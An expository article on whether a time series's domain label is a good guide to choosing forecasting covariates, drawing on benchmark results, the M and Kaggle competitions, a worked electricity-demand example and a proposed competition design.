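Weekly deaths and life expectancy are both demographic series, yet they need different covariates. Public collections of time series usually give each series a domain category, such as energy, retail, macro or demographic, and a forecaster with an unfamiliar series may know little else about it. It is tempting to choose covariates from the label: temperature for energy, promotions for retail, interest rates for macro. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

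1. Series in the same domain respond to the same causes.
2. Someone measures those causes, and the figures reach the forecaster in time.
3. The label therefore tells the forecaster which covariates to try.

This argument is reasonable if "try" means "test", and its premises then only have to hold fairly often. If "try" means adding the covariate to the model without a test, the covariate must also add information beyond the target's own past, its effect must be large enough to stand out from the noise, and the model must be able to use it. Shared causes don't guarantee any of these conditions. For example, income affects tourism almost everywhere, but past arrivals already reflect most of its effect.

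### A starting list for each domain

| Domain and series | First covariates to try | Are future values known? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: electricity demand | Temperature, calendar | Calendar yes, temperature only as a forecast | A response to temperature that changes, for example with rooftop solar |
| Energy: wind and solar output | Wind speed or cloud, sun's position, available capacity | Sun's position yes, weather only as a forecast | Small weather errors that become large power errors |
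| Energy: day-ahead prices | Grid forecasts of demand, wind and solar output | Yes, if published before the auction | Late publication, price spikes |
| Retail: sales | Promotions, prices, holidays, opening days | Yes, as far ahead as the plans are fixed | Changed plans, prices outside the past range |
| Transport, restaurants, hospitals: visits | Holidays, school vacations, planned events | Mostly yes | Few past examples of each holiday |
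| Industry: a company's monthly sales | Leading indicators such as building permits | No, but past values may reach far enough | Chance matches in a short history |
| Macro: growth and inflation | Business surveys, monthly production | No | Revised data, unstable relations |
| Finance: share prices, exchange rates | Often none | No | Traders have already acted on the data |
| Demographic: births, deaths, migration | Age structure, smoking for yearly deaths, temperature and influenza for weekly deaths | Age structure largely, the rest mostly no | Slow drivers that add little to the trend, sudden changes in law |

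Energy takes up three rows because no single list of covariates suits demand, output and prices. The label still narrows the search by ruling out irrelevant series, such as the birth rate when forecasting tomorrow's wind power.

The short list also reduces the risk of chance matches like those in the tyre study. In independent tests at the 5% significance level, at least one of five useless covariates will pass about 23% of the time, compared with about 99% of the time for 100.

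For short-term energy forecasts, the covariate figures usually arrive in time. *Baguan-TS* (2026) tests a foundation model on 27 datasets from Chinese cities, 18 on electricity load and nine on solar output, with the covariates used in production, including weather forecasts and calendar effects. Figures arrive in time much less reliably for macroeconomic series, whose causes may appear in official data only months later. In retail, the plans are available, but they may include a price the shop has never charged. According to Pan and colleagues, existing forecasting benchmarks do not mark whether planned values are new to a series, so benchmark results can't show how much this matters.

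### Average gains for known-future and past-only covariates

If a covariate needed only a plausible causal link and available data to be useful, choosing covariates by subject would lower the error almost everywhere. The tasks in fev-bench allow a rough test of this, because many of their covariates are also in the table, such as temperature for load and promotions for shop sales. Forty-two of the tasks have covariates that change over time. The last column converts the change in skill score into a change in scaled quantile loss.

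| Model | Tasks | Skill score without → with covariates | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | All 42 | 40.9% → 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | All 42 | 34.1% → 42.5% | 13% |
| t0-alpha | 30 with known-future covariates | 36.7% → 43.0% | 10% |
| t0-alpha | 12 with past-only covariates | 32.9% → 35.6% | 4% |

The results for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS come from Shchur and colleagues, who gave TabPFN-TS only the known-future covariates. Its forecasts on the 12 past-only tasks should therefore be the same in both runs. Its whole gain comes from the other 30, where its error fell by about 17%.

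Meyer and colleagues give t0-alpha's gain a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 10.9 points with known-future covariates and 1.0 to 4.2 points with past-only ones. Both gains are therefore unlikely to result from the choice of benchmark tasks alone, but the average for known-future covariates depends heavily on two tasks. The error fell by 51% for German electricity prices and 43% for daily Rossmann sales, and together these tasks account for about two-fifths of the total gain on the logarithmic scale that the skill score uses. On the other 28 tasks, the error fell by only about 6.5% on average.

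Covariates made the forecast worse on 11 of the 30 tasks, by as much as 15% on an electricity series with weather inputs and 15-minute steps. A likely cause is that the model inferred the wrong relation from the history. Inaccurate weather forecasts are an unlikely cause, because public datasets of this kind usually supply measured or reconstructed weather. A plausible covariate can therefore make a forecast worse even when its future values are accurate.

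Two other models show a similar difference between known-future and past-only covariates. *TAFSUT* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026) froze a univariate foundation model and trained a second network to correct its forecasts using covariates. On the same 42 tasks, this lowered the error by 11.2% where the covariates' future values were known and by 1.1% where they were not. The error rose on GVAR, a set of quarterly macroeconomic series. Some of the improvement may not come from the covariates, because the second network also takes the target's history as input and might improve the forecast without them.

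*TiRex-2* (2026) compares a foundation model that accepts covariates with its predecessor, TiRex, which ignores them. On the 18 tasks with only known-future covariates, the new model had a skill score of 49.7%, compared with 42.7% for the old one. On the 12 tasks with only past covariates, the scores were 43.9% and 40.6%. The two models differ in other ways, but judging by the overall scores, the new model's error was only about 1% lower on the 58 tasks with no time-varying covariates. Most of its advantage on the other tasks therefore probably comes from the covariates.

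A better model can matter more than past-only covariates. On the 12 tasks with past-only covariates, TiRex scores 40.6%, five points higher than t0-alpha with covariates.

These results don't fully separate the effect of the type of covariate from the effect of the domain. Of the 30 tasks with known-future covariates, 13 are in energy, 15 in retail and two on air quality. The past-only tasks include four on COVID-19 in Britain, three on the economy, three on wind power and two on shop transactions. Economic series might gain little because nobody knows the covariates' future values or because the economy is hard to predict anyway.

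The wind tasks suggest that the type of covariate matters separately from the domain. They are labelled "energy", but their nine covariates are known only up to the time of the forecast. Bacher and colleagues found that weather forecasts were far more useful than recent output for predicting the next day's solar power. Adding weather forecasts to the wind tasks would probably help in the same way, and their domain label would stay the same.

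### Large differences within energy and retail

A domain label is a good guide to the size of the gain from covariates only if series that share the label gain similar amounts. In the published results, gains differ very widely within a domain. A minus sign means that covariates lowered the error.

| Domain | Series | Model | Change in error with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | German day-ahead prices | t0-alpha | −51% |
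| Energy | Wind and solar output | TiRex-2 | −40% |
| Energy | Power grid data | TiRex-2 | −19% |
| Energy | Electricity series with weather, 15-minute steps | t0-alpha | +15% |
| Energy | Electricity load | TiRex-2 | +35% |
| Retail | Rossmann, daily sales per shop | t0-alpha | −43% |
| Retail | M5, weekly and monthly sales per product | t0-alpha | Less than 2% either way |

The three results for TiRex-2 come from the FETS benchmark by Obermeier and colleagues, who divide energy into nine categories and criticize general benchmarks for treating it as one. TiRex-2's median error fell from 0.558 to 0.334 for wind and solar output, whereas it rose for load, as described earlier. It hardly changed for heat and household load. Since these are medians over groups of series, a single unusual series can't explain the differences.

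The results for t0-alpha are weaker evidence of the typical spread, because Meyer and colleagues singled out some of them as extremes. Some also rest on few forecasts: the German price task has only 20 one-day forecasts, and each M5 task has forecasts from a single date, though for 30,490 series. There are no published averages for energy and retail from the same t0-alpha ablation, so it is impossible to say how much of the total variation the domain label explains. Ansari and colleagues report substantial gains for Chronos-2 in both domains, which suggests that the two averages differ less than individual series do.

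A test on filling gaps in French data supports the same conclusion. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) pairs solar output with sunshine, wind output with wind speed, and electricity demand with temperature, and describes the dependence on covariates as ranging from weak to critical. Filling a gap is easier than forecasting because the model also has data from after the gap.

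The formula for the value of a known covariate helps explain such differences. The share of the mean squared error that the covariate removes is

β²σx² / (β²σx² + σε²)

A domain label suggests at most what the covariate x is, not the strength of its effect β, its unpredictable variation σx or the remaining noise σε. In the earlier example of electricity demand, these three values were 1, 3 and 4, so temperature removed 9/25, or 36%, of the squared error. A single household's electricity use is also "energy" data, but if it responds to temperature in the same proportion and has five times as much noise relative to its average, the share is 9/409, or about 2%.

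The gain also depends on the model, which the domain label doesn't describe either. *Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a foundation model with and without artificial covariates that influenced the target. The version trained only with uninformative covariates made much less use of real ones, and the gap was widest on the datasets where covariates helped most.

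### What "micro" and "other" leave out

The M competitions use broader labels than energy or retail. The fourth, held in 2018, sorted 100,000 series into six categories. The examples in the table are invented, but the two series in each pair could share a label.

| Label | Series in the 2018 competition | One possible series | Another possible series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 25,121 | Ice-cream sales at a kiosk: temperature | Detergent sales in a supermarket: promotions |
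| Finance | 24,534 | An exchange rate: probably no covariate | Card payments at a bank: paydays and holidays |
| Macro | 19,402 | Economic growth: business surveys | Consumer energy prices: wholesale gas prices |
| Industry | 18,798 | Cement output: building permits | Electricity generation: temperature |
| Demographic | 8,708 | Weekly deaths: temperature and influenza | Number of 30-year-olds: the number of 20-year-olds ten years earlier |
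| Other | 3,437 | Anything | Anything |

"Micro" generally means that a series describes a single company or product rather than a whole industry or economy, so the label describes the scale of the series but not what makes it change. One micro series might depend on weather, another on promotions, and a third, such as a manufacturer's monthly sales of spare parts for lifts, on neither. Even if the organizers had designed the six labels for choosing covariates, there would be too few to separate all the cases. A series may or may not respond to each of weather, promotions, holidays and a leading indicator, which gives 16 possible combinations.

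Labels also depend on who assigns them. The 2018 competition put all 414 of its hourly series under "other". GIFT-Eval, a later benchmark, puts the same hourly dataset under economics and finance, while Ansari and colleagues list it as "various". The fev-bench collection puts world life expectancy and carbon dioxide emissions under economics, although the M competitions would probably class life expectancy as demographic. A rule that picks covariates by label would give the same series different covariates in different collections.

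A series' frequency, which every collection records, often rules out more candidate covariates than its domain label does. About 95% of the series in the 2018 competition are yearly, quarterly or monthly. In a micro series of yearly totals, each total covers every season and nearly every holiday, so a holiday calendar can explain almost none of the variation, but a daily micro series may depend heavily on the calendar.

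### Facts that narrow the choice further

Knowing what makes the target depart from its usual pattern helps most in choosing covariates. A city's electricity demand and a kiosk's ice-cream sales have different domain labels, but both depend on the weather, so a forecast of tomorrow's weather could help with both. School meals and morning bus journeys both decrease during school vacations. By contrast, tomorrow's electricity price and a country's electricity use in 2040 share a label but hardly any covariates. Someone who works with the series can often name the causes in a few minutes, as the supply chain manager in the tyre study did by providing keywords for the indicator search.

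A cause that matters at one horizon may be useless at another. Population growth raises electricity demand over decades, but not noticeably between today and tomorrow. A hospital planning tomorrow's shifts can use tonight's snow forecast, but one planning next winter's shifts can use only the holiday calendar and the season's usual weather. For each candidate covariate, the forecaster should therefore ask whether it can change the target between the forecast date and the date being predicted, and whether today's data contain any sign of that change.

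The frequency of the data affects which covariates help. Short-lived effects, such as those of a promotion, largely disappear in monthly or quarterly totals. Population ageing is too slow to detect in noisy daily hospital arrivals, but it may account for most of their growth over ten years.

Aggregation, meaning how many people, products or sites a series adds together, mainly affects the noise σε. The earlier results for single homes and single products suggest that the same covariate deserves more effort when the series covers a region or a product category. Obermeier and colleagues classify energy forecasts by spatial aggregation, horizon, grid level, time resolution and outside influences. Such a classification is a better basis for choosing covariates than the label "energy" alone.

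The last check is whether the covariate's future values are known, because this can rule out a candidate that all the other facts favour. A competitor's price may be the main reason a shop's sales change, but the shop rarely knows what that price will be next month. The shop can still test past prices, though the results for past-only covariates suggest the gain will be small.

### A procedure for choosing covariates

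A forecaster can turn these facts into four steps:

1. List candidates by cause. Make univariate forecasts for many past dates, find the largest errors and ask what happened on those days. The domain table can supply candidates that this search misses.
2. Discard what is unavailable at forecast time. For each candidate, write down the latest value that existed at the hour of the forecast. If the future value was unknown, replace it with a forecast issued by then, or with an older value.
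3. Run the same model with and without each candidate from several past dates. Use archived forecasts of the covariates and first releases of economic figures, not the values known today.
4. Keep what helps consistently, and check the final choice on later dates that played no part in it.

Archived forecasts can be hard to find, so it may save time to test the covariate's actual values first. If actual temperatures don't improve a demand forecast, forecast temperatures are unlikely to. Day-ahead electricity prices are an exception, because bidders respond to the wind they expect rather than the wind that arrives.

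The results from different dates also show how certain the gain is. For each date i, let

dᵢ = error without the covariate − error with it

The average of these differences estimates the gain, and its standard error is roughly their standard deviation divided by √n for n dates. The dates should be far enough apart that one heatwave or strike doesn't affect several of them. Testing causes one group at a time is also less likely to produce chance matches than searching through every combination.

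Hourly electricity demand in Victoria is a good series for trying the procedure. In the 2024 test described earlier, Meyer and colleagues did not run the same model with and without covariates, and the 62 days they tested included no winter days and only three of the state's 13 public holidays that year.

Suppose that at 6 p.m. a forecaster predicts electricity demand for each hour of the next day. A model that uses only past demand makes its largest errors on days that turn suddenly hot, unusually sunny or cloudy days, and holidays. The candidate covariates are therefore temperature, rooftop solar output and the holiday calendar. The forecaster adds wholesale prices, because some factories cut their use when electricity is expensive, but leaves out population, which barely changes overnight.

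At 6 p.m., the holiday calendar is known but tomorrow's temperature and solar output are not, so the forecaster uses archived forecasts of temperature and sunshine issued before 6 p.m. each day. Prices are available only up to that hour. Meyer and colleagues filled some missing hours in the Melbourne weather station's record from a reconstruction of past weather. This is harmless for the distant past, but the forecaster should check that no values for the latest hours come from data published after 6 p.m.

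The test uses 48 days, 12 in each season, about a week apart and on different weekdays. The errors below are invented and are in megawatts. Each column adds one input to those used in the previous column.

| Season | Past demand and holidays | Plus temperature forecast | Plus sunshine forecast | Plus past prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 510 | 400 | 365 | 334 |
| Autumn | 315 | 300 | 285 | 290 |
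| Winter | 335 | 304 | 300 | 310 |
| Spring | 412 | 380 | 330 | 334 |
| Average | 393 | 346 | 320 | 317 |

Temperature lowers the error in every season, by 47 megawatts on average. If the daily differences have a standard deviation of 160 megawatts, the standard error is 23, about half the gain. Sunshine also helps in every season, though barely in winter. Past prices lower the average error by 3 megawatts, but they raise the error in every season except summer. The forecaster keeps temperature and sunshine, and either drops prices or tests them again over several summers.

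Holidays need a separate test because 48 days will contain only one or two of them. The forecaster can compare errors with and without a holiday indicator on all 13 holidays in each of several years, then check that forecasts for ordinary days have not become worse.

A company with 30,000 products can't test each one this way, but it can group them by what drives their sales, how often they sell and how far ahead it must order, then run the test once per group. Ice cream would then share a group with charcoal, but might not share one with frozen peas, even though they are in the same freezer aisle.

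## Why most forecasting competitions leave covariates out, and what follows

Public forecasting competitions offer limited help to a forecaster who has to test covariates one by one. Organizers usually give entrants the history of many series, hold back the later values, and score the entrants' forecasts against them. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 17 major competitions, 11 of which gave entrants at least some outside data. Ten of those 11 each cover a single field, such as retail or energy. The three large competitions that span many domains, M, M3 and M4, supplied only the series themselves. These three are also among the most cited, so much of the general advice on forecasting methods rests on tests without covariates.

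### The M competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and various colleagues have organized six M competitions.

| Competition | Year | Series | Outside information for entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1982 | 1,001 | None |
| M2 | 1993 | 29 | Answers from the companies, plus whatever the forecasters knew |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | None |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | None |
| M5 | 2020 | 42,840 | Prices, events and food-benefit days |
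| M6 | 2022–23 | 100 | Anything the entrants could find |

The first competition compared 21 extrapolative methods, which use only a series' own past. Armstrong and Lusk (1983) explain in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* that all the methods were of this kind because no data on causal variables were available.

M3 and M4 were much larger but still had no covariates. This was partly a choice, because the main dispute at the time was whether complex statistical methods beat simple ones, and past values were enough to test that. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* covers only contests that provide just the history of the data, so it leaves out M2.

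The M4 competition did not even give entrants dates for the series, so they could not add a holiday calendar, which is normally free, or tell whether a daily series covered five days a week or seven. This probably mattered little for the 95,000 yearly, quarterly and monthly series, but it could have mattered a lot for the other 5,000.

Fry and Brundage (2019), drawing on their experience at Google, called the contest a huge success in *The M4 forecasting competition*, but noted differences from the problems they worked on. Bojer and Meldgaard summarize practitioners' criticism as two complaints, both of which the organizers accepted: M4 had too few weekly, daily and hourly series, and it left out information that businesses normally have, such as covariates and the way products and stores add up to totals.

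Hyndman had also asked for future contests to include covariates, to test whether they make forecasts more accurate. M5 included them, and Makridakis and colleagues describe its design as a response to these requests. The results gave only a partial answer, because the organizers ran two simple methods with and without covariates (see the section on retail) but did not require entrants to do the same.

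### Outside information in M2 and M6

M2 was an early attempt to meet the objection that real forecasters know more than a series' past values. According to *The M2-competition* (1993), five forecasters received 23 series from four companies, plus six macroeconomic series. They forecast the next 15 months, and did so again a year later with new data. They could use their own judgement and ask the companies about anything relevant, such as a machine breakdown, a steep price increase or a coming strike at a competitor.

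The extra information brought little or no gain in accuracy over earlier studies. This is weak evidence against covariates, because 29 series are very few and each forecaster mixed statistics, judgement and company information. The forecasters also had to send their questions through an intermediary, according to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's page *M2 competition*. The statistician Chris Chatfield, who took part, felt they still had less access to the companies than forecasters have in practice.

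M6 went further, because it ran live on financial markets and entrants could use any public news or data. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that they forecast the relative performance of assets and made investment decisions, using models or pure judgement. Across all participants, the correlation between forecasting and investment performance was almost zero, possibly because some chose their investments without making serious forecasts. The contest can't show which outside data were useful, since each team could use a different mix.

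### Energy and Kaggle contests

Contests about a single domain supply covariates more often. All three Global Energy Forecasting Competitions supplied weather data in some form, though not always for the period to be forecast. Kaggle, a website where companies post prediction problems with prize money, has held several sales contests with covariates. The table covers the six contests that Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed. The third column compares the winner's error with that of the better of two simple forecasts, one that repeats the last value and one that repeats the value from a season earlier.

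| Contest | Covariates supplied | Winner's error compared with the simple forecast | What leading entrants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | Holidays, promotions, temperature, fuel prices, consumer prices, unemployment | −27% | Holidays were crucial, the rest added little |
| Walmart in stormy weather, 2015 | Detailed weather | −30% | Weather helped little |
| Rossmann, 2015 | Promotions, holidays, weather, Google searches | −74% | Promotions and holidays were essential |
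| Wikipedia page views, 2017 | None | −27% | Past page views were enough to win |
| Favorita groceries, 2018 | Promotions, holidays, oil prices | −60% | Most inputs were averages of past sales |
| Japanese restaurants, 2018 | Reservations, holidays | −27% | Reservations and recoded holidays helped |

Bojer and Meldgaard conclude that promotions, holidays and events were highly useful in most contests that supplied them. Weather and economic variables brought no significant benefit, even though entrants received their actual values. These findings agree with much of the evidence from retail and company sales, but they are based on what entrants chose to write about their methods.

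The third column does not measure the value of covariates, because Bojer and Meldgaard scored the simple forecasts themselves but did not rerun the winning models without covariates. The Wikipedia winner had no covariates and still improved on the simple forecast by 27%, the same as the winners of the first Walmart contest and the restaurant contest. The contests also used different error measures.

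The stormy-weather contest was a particularly poor test of weather data. Entrants had to fill a seven-day gap in sales around each storm, and they could see sales on both sides of the gap. Weather data is much less useful to a model that already has sales from after the gap.

Contests with covariates have continued, including a sales forecasting contest that Rohlik, a Czech online grocer, held on Kaggle in 2025. The daily version of the contest data in fev-bench has 13 known-future covariates, one past-only covariate and seven static ones. Two live platforms from 2026, TS-Arena and Impermanent, collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, so the outcomes cannot be in any model's training data.

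### Benchmarks for machine learning

Developers of foundation models rely more on fixed benchmarks than on competitions. Shchur and colleagues counted the tasks in eight general benchmarks and found none with covariates. The table also shows the number of multivariate tasks, in which a model forecasts several target series together.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Multivariate tasks | Tasks with covariates |
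|---|---|---|---|
| Monash | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| LTSF | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| TFB | 116 | 25 | 0 |
| BasicTS+ | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ProbTS | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| TSFM-Bench | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| TIME | 50 | 36 | 0 |
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | 43 | 0 |
| fev-bench | 100 | 35 | 46 |

Of the 420 tasks in the first eight benchmarks, 168 are multivariate. On fev-bench's 35 multivariate tasks, forecasting the targets together raised Chronos-2's skill score only from 54.4% to 55.0%. Adding covariates raised the score by 6.1 points on the 42 tasks where the covariates change over time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but the older benchmarks seem to have concentrated on the less useful kind of extra series.

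Some of the missing covariates were in the original data. M5 and Rossmann both came with them, but earlier collections kept only the sales figures. A model tested on that version of Rossmann has to forecast a drugstore's sales without its promotion plan.

### How Shchur and colleagues built fev-bench

Shchur and colleagues started from existing collections, including Monash and GIFT-Eval. These had no covariates, so the researchers added data from Kaggle contests, the energy competitions and specialized archives, for a total of 96 datasets in seven domains. Thirty tasks have known-future covariates, 24 have past-only ones and 19 have static ones, and many tasks have more than one kind.

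Older benchmarks often test the same data at several horizons, which adds tasks but little new evidence. Shchur and colleagues instead gave each dataset one realistic horizon, such as a week for hourly electricity demand. They tested small datasets from up to 20 starting dates, but used only one starting date for datasets with more than 2,000 series. They also drew 1,000 random samples of tasks and recalculated the comparison on each to see whether a ranking depended on the choice of tasks.

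Models may also have trained on the public data used for testing. Developers have to report any overlap. Shchur and colleagues then replace the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older foundation model that ignores covariates. This removes the unfair advantage, along with any credit for using covariates well on that task.

fev-bench fills only part of the gap. Of the 42 tasks with time-varying covariates, 33 are in energy or retail. The restaurant task leaves out the reservations and holidays that Kaggle supplied, and two tasks on hospital admissions have no holiday calendar. The benchmark therefore says little about covariates outside energy and retail.

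Some of the benchmark's known-future covariates would not have been known when the forecasts were made, so gains on those tasks are ex post results. The Walmart task has a 39-week horizon, ten known-future covariates and no past-only ones. The original contest's covariates included temperature, fuel prices and unemployment, so the task apparently gives the model their actual values up to nine months ahead. The task based on the 2014 energy competition also has a known-future covariate, almost certainly temperature, although the original entrants received no weather data for the period they had to forecast.

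The economic data have a similar problem. Shchur and colleagues use the August 2025 version of FRED-MD, a monthly collection of US economic series, for every starting date. A forecast for an earlier year therefore uses revised figures that were not available at the time.

### Why organizers leave covariates out

Competitions leave covariates out partly to keep the data secret. If entrants know that a series is French electricity demand in 2016, they can look up the actual values. Organizers who use old data hide names and dates to prevent this, which also stops entrants from adding French weather data. Makridakis and Fry's review defends the decision to withhold dates in M4 on these grounds. Companies have their own reasons for secrecy, and the M2 organizers multiplied each company's figures by a constant to disguise them.

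Licences can also prevent organizers from publishing covariates. In the 2011 tourism competition, models with economic variables did worse than univariate methods. But Free Range Statistics' *Tourism competition data* explains that the public release of the data could include only the tourism series, because of the conditions attached to the rest. So other researchers can't check whether better methods or different delays would have made the economic variables useful.

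Matching covariates to series also takes work. One calendar and one price file serve all 30,490 product series in M5 because the series come from the same retailer. The 100,000 series in M4 come from many countries, companies and domains. Even at an optimistic five minutes per series, finding a suitable covariate for each would take more than 8,000 hours.

Makridakis, Fry and colleagues say that covariates should contain only information that was available when the forecast was made, and this is the hardest requirement to meet. A wind power contest may therefore include short-term weather forecasts but not the weather that followed. Organizers who build a contest from old records often have only the measured weather. They can search for archived forecasts, supply the measurements and so exaggerate the value of weather data, or leave weather out, which is by far the easiest option.

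Some covariates reveal the target almost directly. The number of customers in a Rossmann shop on a given day predicts that day's sales very well, so releasing future customer counts would have changed the problem the contest posed.

### What a contest without covariates can't show

A contest that supplies only the target series can't measure how much covariates help. It can also rank methods in the wrong order for anyone who has covariates. In the electricity load tests by Obermeier and colleagues, TimesFM was more accurate than Chronos-2 without covariates but much less accurate with them. A utility that chose TimesFM based on the test without covariates, then added weather data, would have ended up with the less accurate model.

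The Kaggle results suggest that leaving covariates out can make some classes of methods look worse than they are. Boosted trees and neural networks won the four later contests, and Bojer and Meldgaard attribute this partly to the methods' ability to use outside information and learn from many series at once. However, these methods had also improved since the two earlier contests, so covariates are only one possible explanation.

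Benchmarks also influence what developers build. Shchur and colleagues tested nine foundation models, seven of which ignore covariates, and they attribute this to the lack of suitable benchmarks. That is plausible, since developers get no credit on GIFT-Eval for supporting covariates, which it never uses. The lack of training data with covariates is probably just as important. Newer models such as TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3 accept covariates.

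Supplying covariates does not solve the problem by itself. M5 supplied them but did not show how much they helped the winning teams. *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, a 2025 review, still lists the influence of covariates among the questions that competitions have not studied systematically, and recommends studying them in the style of the M competitions.

### The case for univariate contests

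There are good arguments for univariate competitions. Many series, including most exchange rates, have no useful covariate, or none whose future values are known. Even a forecaster with good covariates needs a strong univariate model, both as part of the forecast and as the benchmark for the model with covariates. Univariate competitions can also be very large. M4 included 100,000 series, and a competition with carefully matched covariates is unlikely to include as many.

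Giving every entrant the same series without covariates also makes the comparison fair. If entrants collect their own data, as in M6, the winner may simply have bought a better data feed. But fairness only requires that everyone get the same inputs, and these can include covariates, as in M5, where every team received the same prices and calendar.

Univariate models also do well on fev-bench, even though it includes covariates. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 don't use covariates but take second and third place, with skill scores of 42.6% and 42.2%. TabPFN-TS, which uses known-future covariates, scores 41.5%. Replacing a weak model can therefore help more than adding covariates to it.

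The ranking understates what covariates can do because 58 of the 100 tasks have no covariates that change over time. Chronos-2 ranks first with 47.3%. Its published scores, when combined, suggest that it would still rank first without covariates, with about 44.8%. Covariates thus account for roughly half of its lead over TiRex, even though they affect fewer than half of the tasks.

### A fairer design

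A contest could measure the value of covariates with fairly small changes to existing designs:

1. Record two dates for every covariate value: the date it describes and the date it became available. The weather data would be the forecasts issued at the time, the economic data would be first releases, and the promotion plan would be the one in force on the forecast date.
2. Ask entrants for code instead of forecasts. The organizers run each entry with covariates and again without them, and retrain it for the second run if it needs training.
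3. Repeat both runs from many starting dates over at least a year, so that the test includes winter and summer, ordinary weeks and holidays.
4. Publish the results for each domain and each type of covariate, including the cases where covariates made the forecast worse.

Retraining matters because a model that learned to rely on temperature may fail badly when temperature is missing. Its error without covariates would then be too high, and the covariates would seem more valuable than they are. The two runs should also have separate prizes, because if the organizers rewarded the difference in error between the runs, an entrant could win by submitting a poor univariate model.

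A third run using the covariates' actual values would give the ex post result. Comparing it with the first run would show how much accuracy is lost by having to forecast the covariates.

Makridakis, Fry and colleagues already recommend contests based on submitted code, partly because the organizers can then test each entry on forecasts starting from many dates. They regard M5's single 28-day test period as a weakness. Entrants also tend to drop out of contests with many rounds, which is less of a problem when they submit their code once.

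A live contest would make secrecy unnecessary, because nobody can look up next month's electricity demand. The organizers could name the region, and entrants could use its weather forecasts and holidays. The organizers would still have to save every covariate as it stood on each forecast date, so that developers can run the same test on later models. Entrants would also have to wait for results, which makes live contests impractical for developers who want to test a change to their model the same day.

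Parts of this design already exist. The 2024 contest on wind and solar power ran live with real weather forecasts, but it did not require a run without them. Obermeier and colleagues ran models with and without archived weather forecasts, but they tested only three foundation models and used only energy data. Retail would be a good place to try the full design next, because a chain that saves its promotion plan every week already has the archive the contest needs.
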